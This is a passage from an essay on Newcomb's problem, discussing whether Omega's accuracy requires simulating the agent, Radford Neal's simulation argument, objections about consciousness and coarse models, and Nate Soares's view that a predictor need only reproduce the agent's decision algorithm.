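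Some agents are also simple enough for Omega to prove what they will do. In *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, Omega searches for proofs about the agent's program without running it. With a visible box, Omega would prove what the program returns when its input is a full box, so no simulated copy of the agent ever sees one. An agent that sees the million can therefore be sure it is not a simulation, and a CDT agent takes both boxes. Omega can prove this, so it leaves the box empty. The same CDT agent thus behaves differently with an Omega that runs programs than with an equally accurate one that proves theorems about them, while a UDT agent leaves the thousand in both cases.

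Neal argued in 2006 that anyone who doubts the simulation argument should at least hint at how else a predictor could be so accurate. A predictor might instead prove what a computer program will do, though it's hard to imagine a proof about a person whose choice may depend on a broken pencil. An agent that doesn't know Omega's method has less need to settle whether such accuracy requires simulation. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that Omega runs simulations, its own chance of being one is between 0.5% and 1%, which is still above the 0.1% threshold.

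A similar calculation weakens the objection that simulations might not be conscious. Neal accepts that if a simulation were a "zombie", which behaves like a person but experiences nothing, people who knew they were conscious would know they were real. He would then treat the prediction like one based on categories and take both boxes. But an agent that gives functionalism even a 1% chance is again above the threshold. Being sure of one's own consciousness also doesn't help, because the zombie would reason in the same words, say that it was conscious and therefore real, and take both boxes, so Omega would leave the real box empty.

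A simulation may also be too coarse to contain the agent. Neal doubts that anyone could copy a human brain perfectly, because quantum mechanics rules out copying it exactly without disturbing it. He thinks a close copy may be possible but would sometimes choose differently from the original. A much cruder model might represent the agent's reasoning about money but leave out the feeling of the floor. If the agent knew this, it could notice the floor, conclude that it was not a simulation, and take both boxes. To predict accurately, Omega would have to account for that inference, which it could do without simulating the floor. The agent would then find an empty box, for the same reason that CDT agents usually do.

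### Where a decision algorithm is

Nate Soares responds to such cases by arguing that Omega doesn't need to contain the whole person. He distinguishes a person from their decision algorithm, the much smaller part that settles a simple choice. He imagines that Omega has a little sister, Omicron, who can't predict what picture someone would draw but can easily work out whether they will one-box. Omicron doesn't reproduce the person's memories or sensations. But by reasoning accurately about the algorithm's result, she produces another instance of the algorithm, in the sense that matters, before the box is filled.

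On this view, Omicron can use a proof just as well as a simulation, and the agent need not wonder whether it is conscious or real. An agent at a visible box may be certain that it is real and still leave the thousand, because the algorithm that determines its choice also determined Omicron's forecast. In the simulation argument, by contrast, an agent affects either the forecast or the real choice but not both, as Cooper and colleagues point out.

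The drawback is that the agent again needs an account of when two different processes carry out the same algorithm, which Gary Drescher had asked Wei Dai for. The simulation argument replaces that question with the question of which processes contain someone who could be the agent. CDT needs an answer to this second question to do without a theory of mathematical dependence, but with thresholds near 1 in 1,000, a rough answer will often be enough.

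The philosopher Joe Carlsmith told Soares that controlling something far away would still feel magical to him, because he identifies with his whole self and not with a fragment. Soares replied that the shared algorithm governs both places, and that neither person controls the other. He added that the fragment is larger in some people than in others. Someone who has settled on a decision theory applies a short calculation that Omicron can follow, but someone still torn between theories draws on temperament, memories and the arguments they heard last, so a predictor would have to reproduce much more of the person. Neal's claim that prediction requires simulating thought is most plausible for people who are still undecided.
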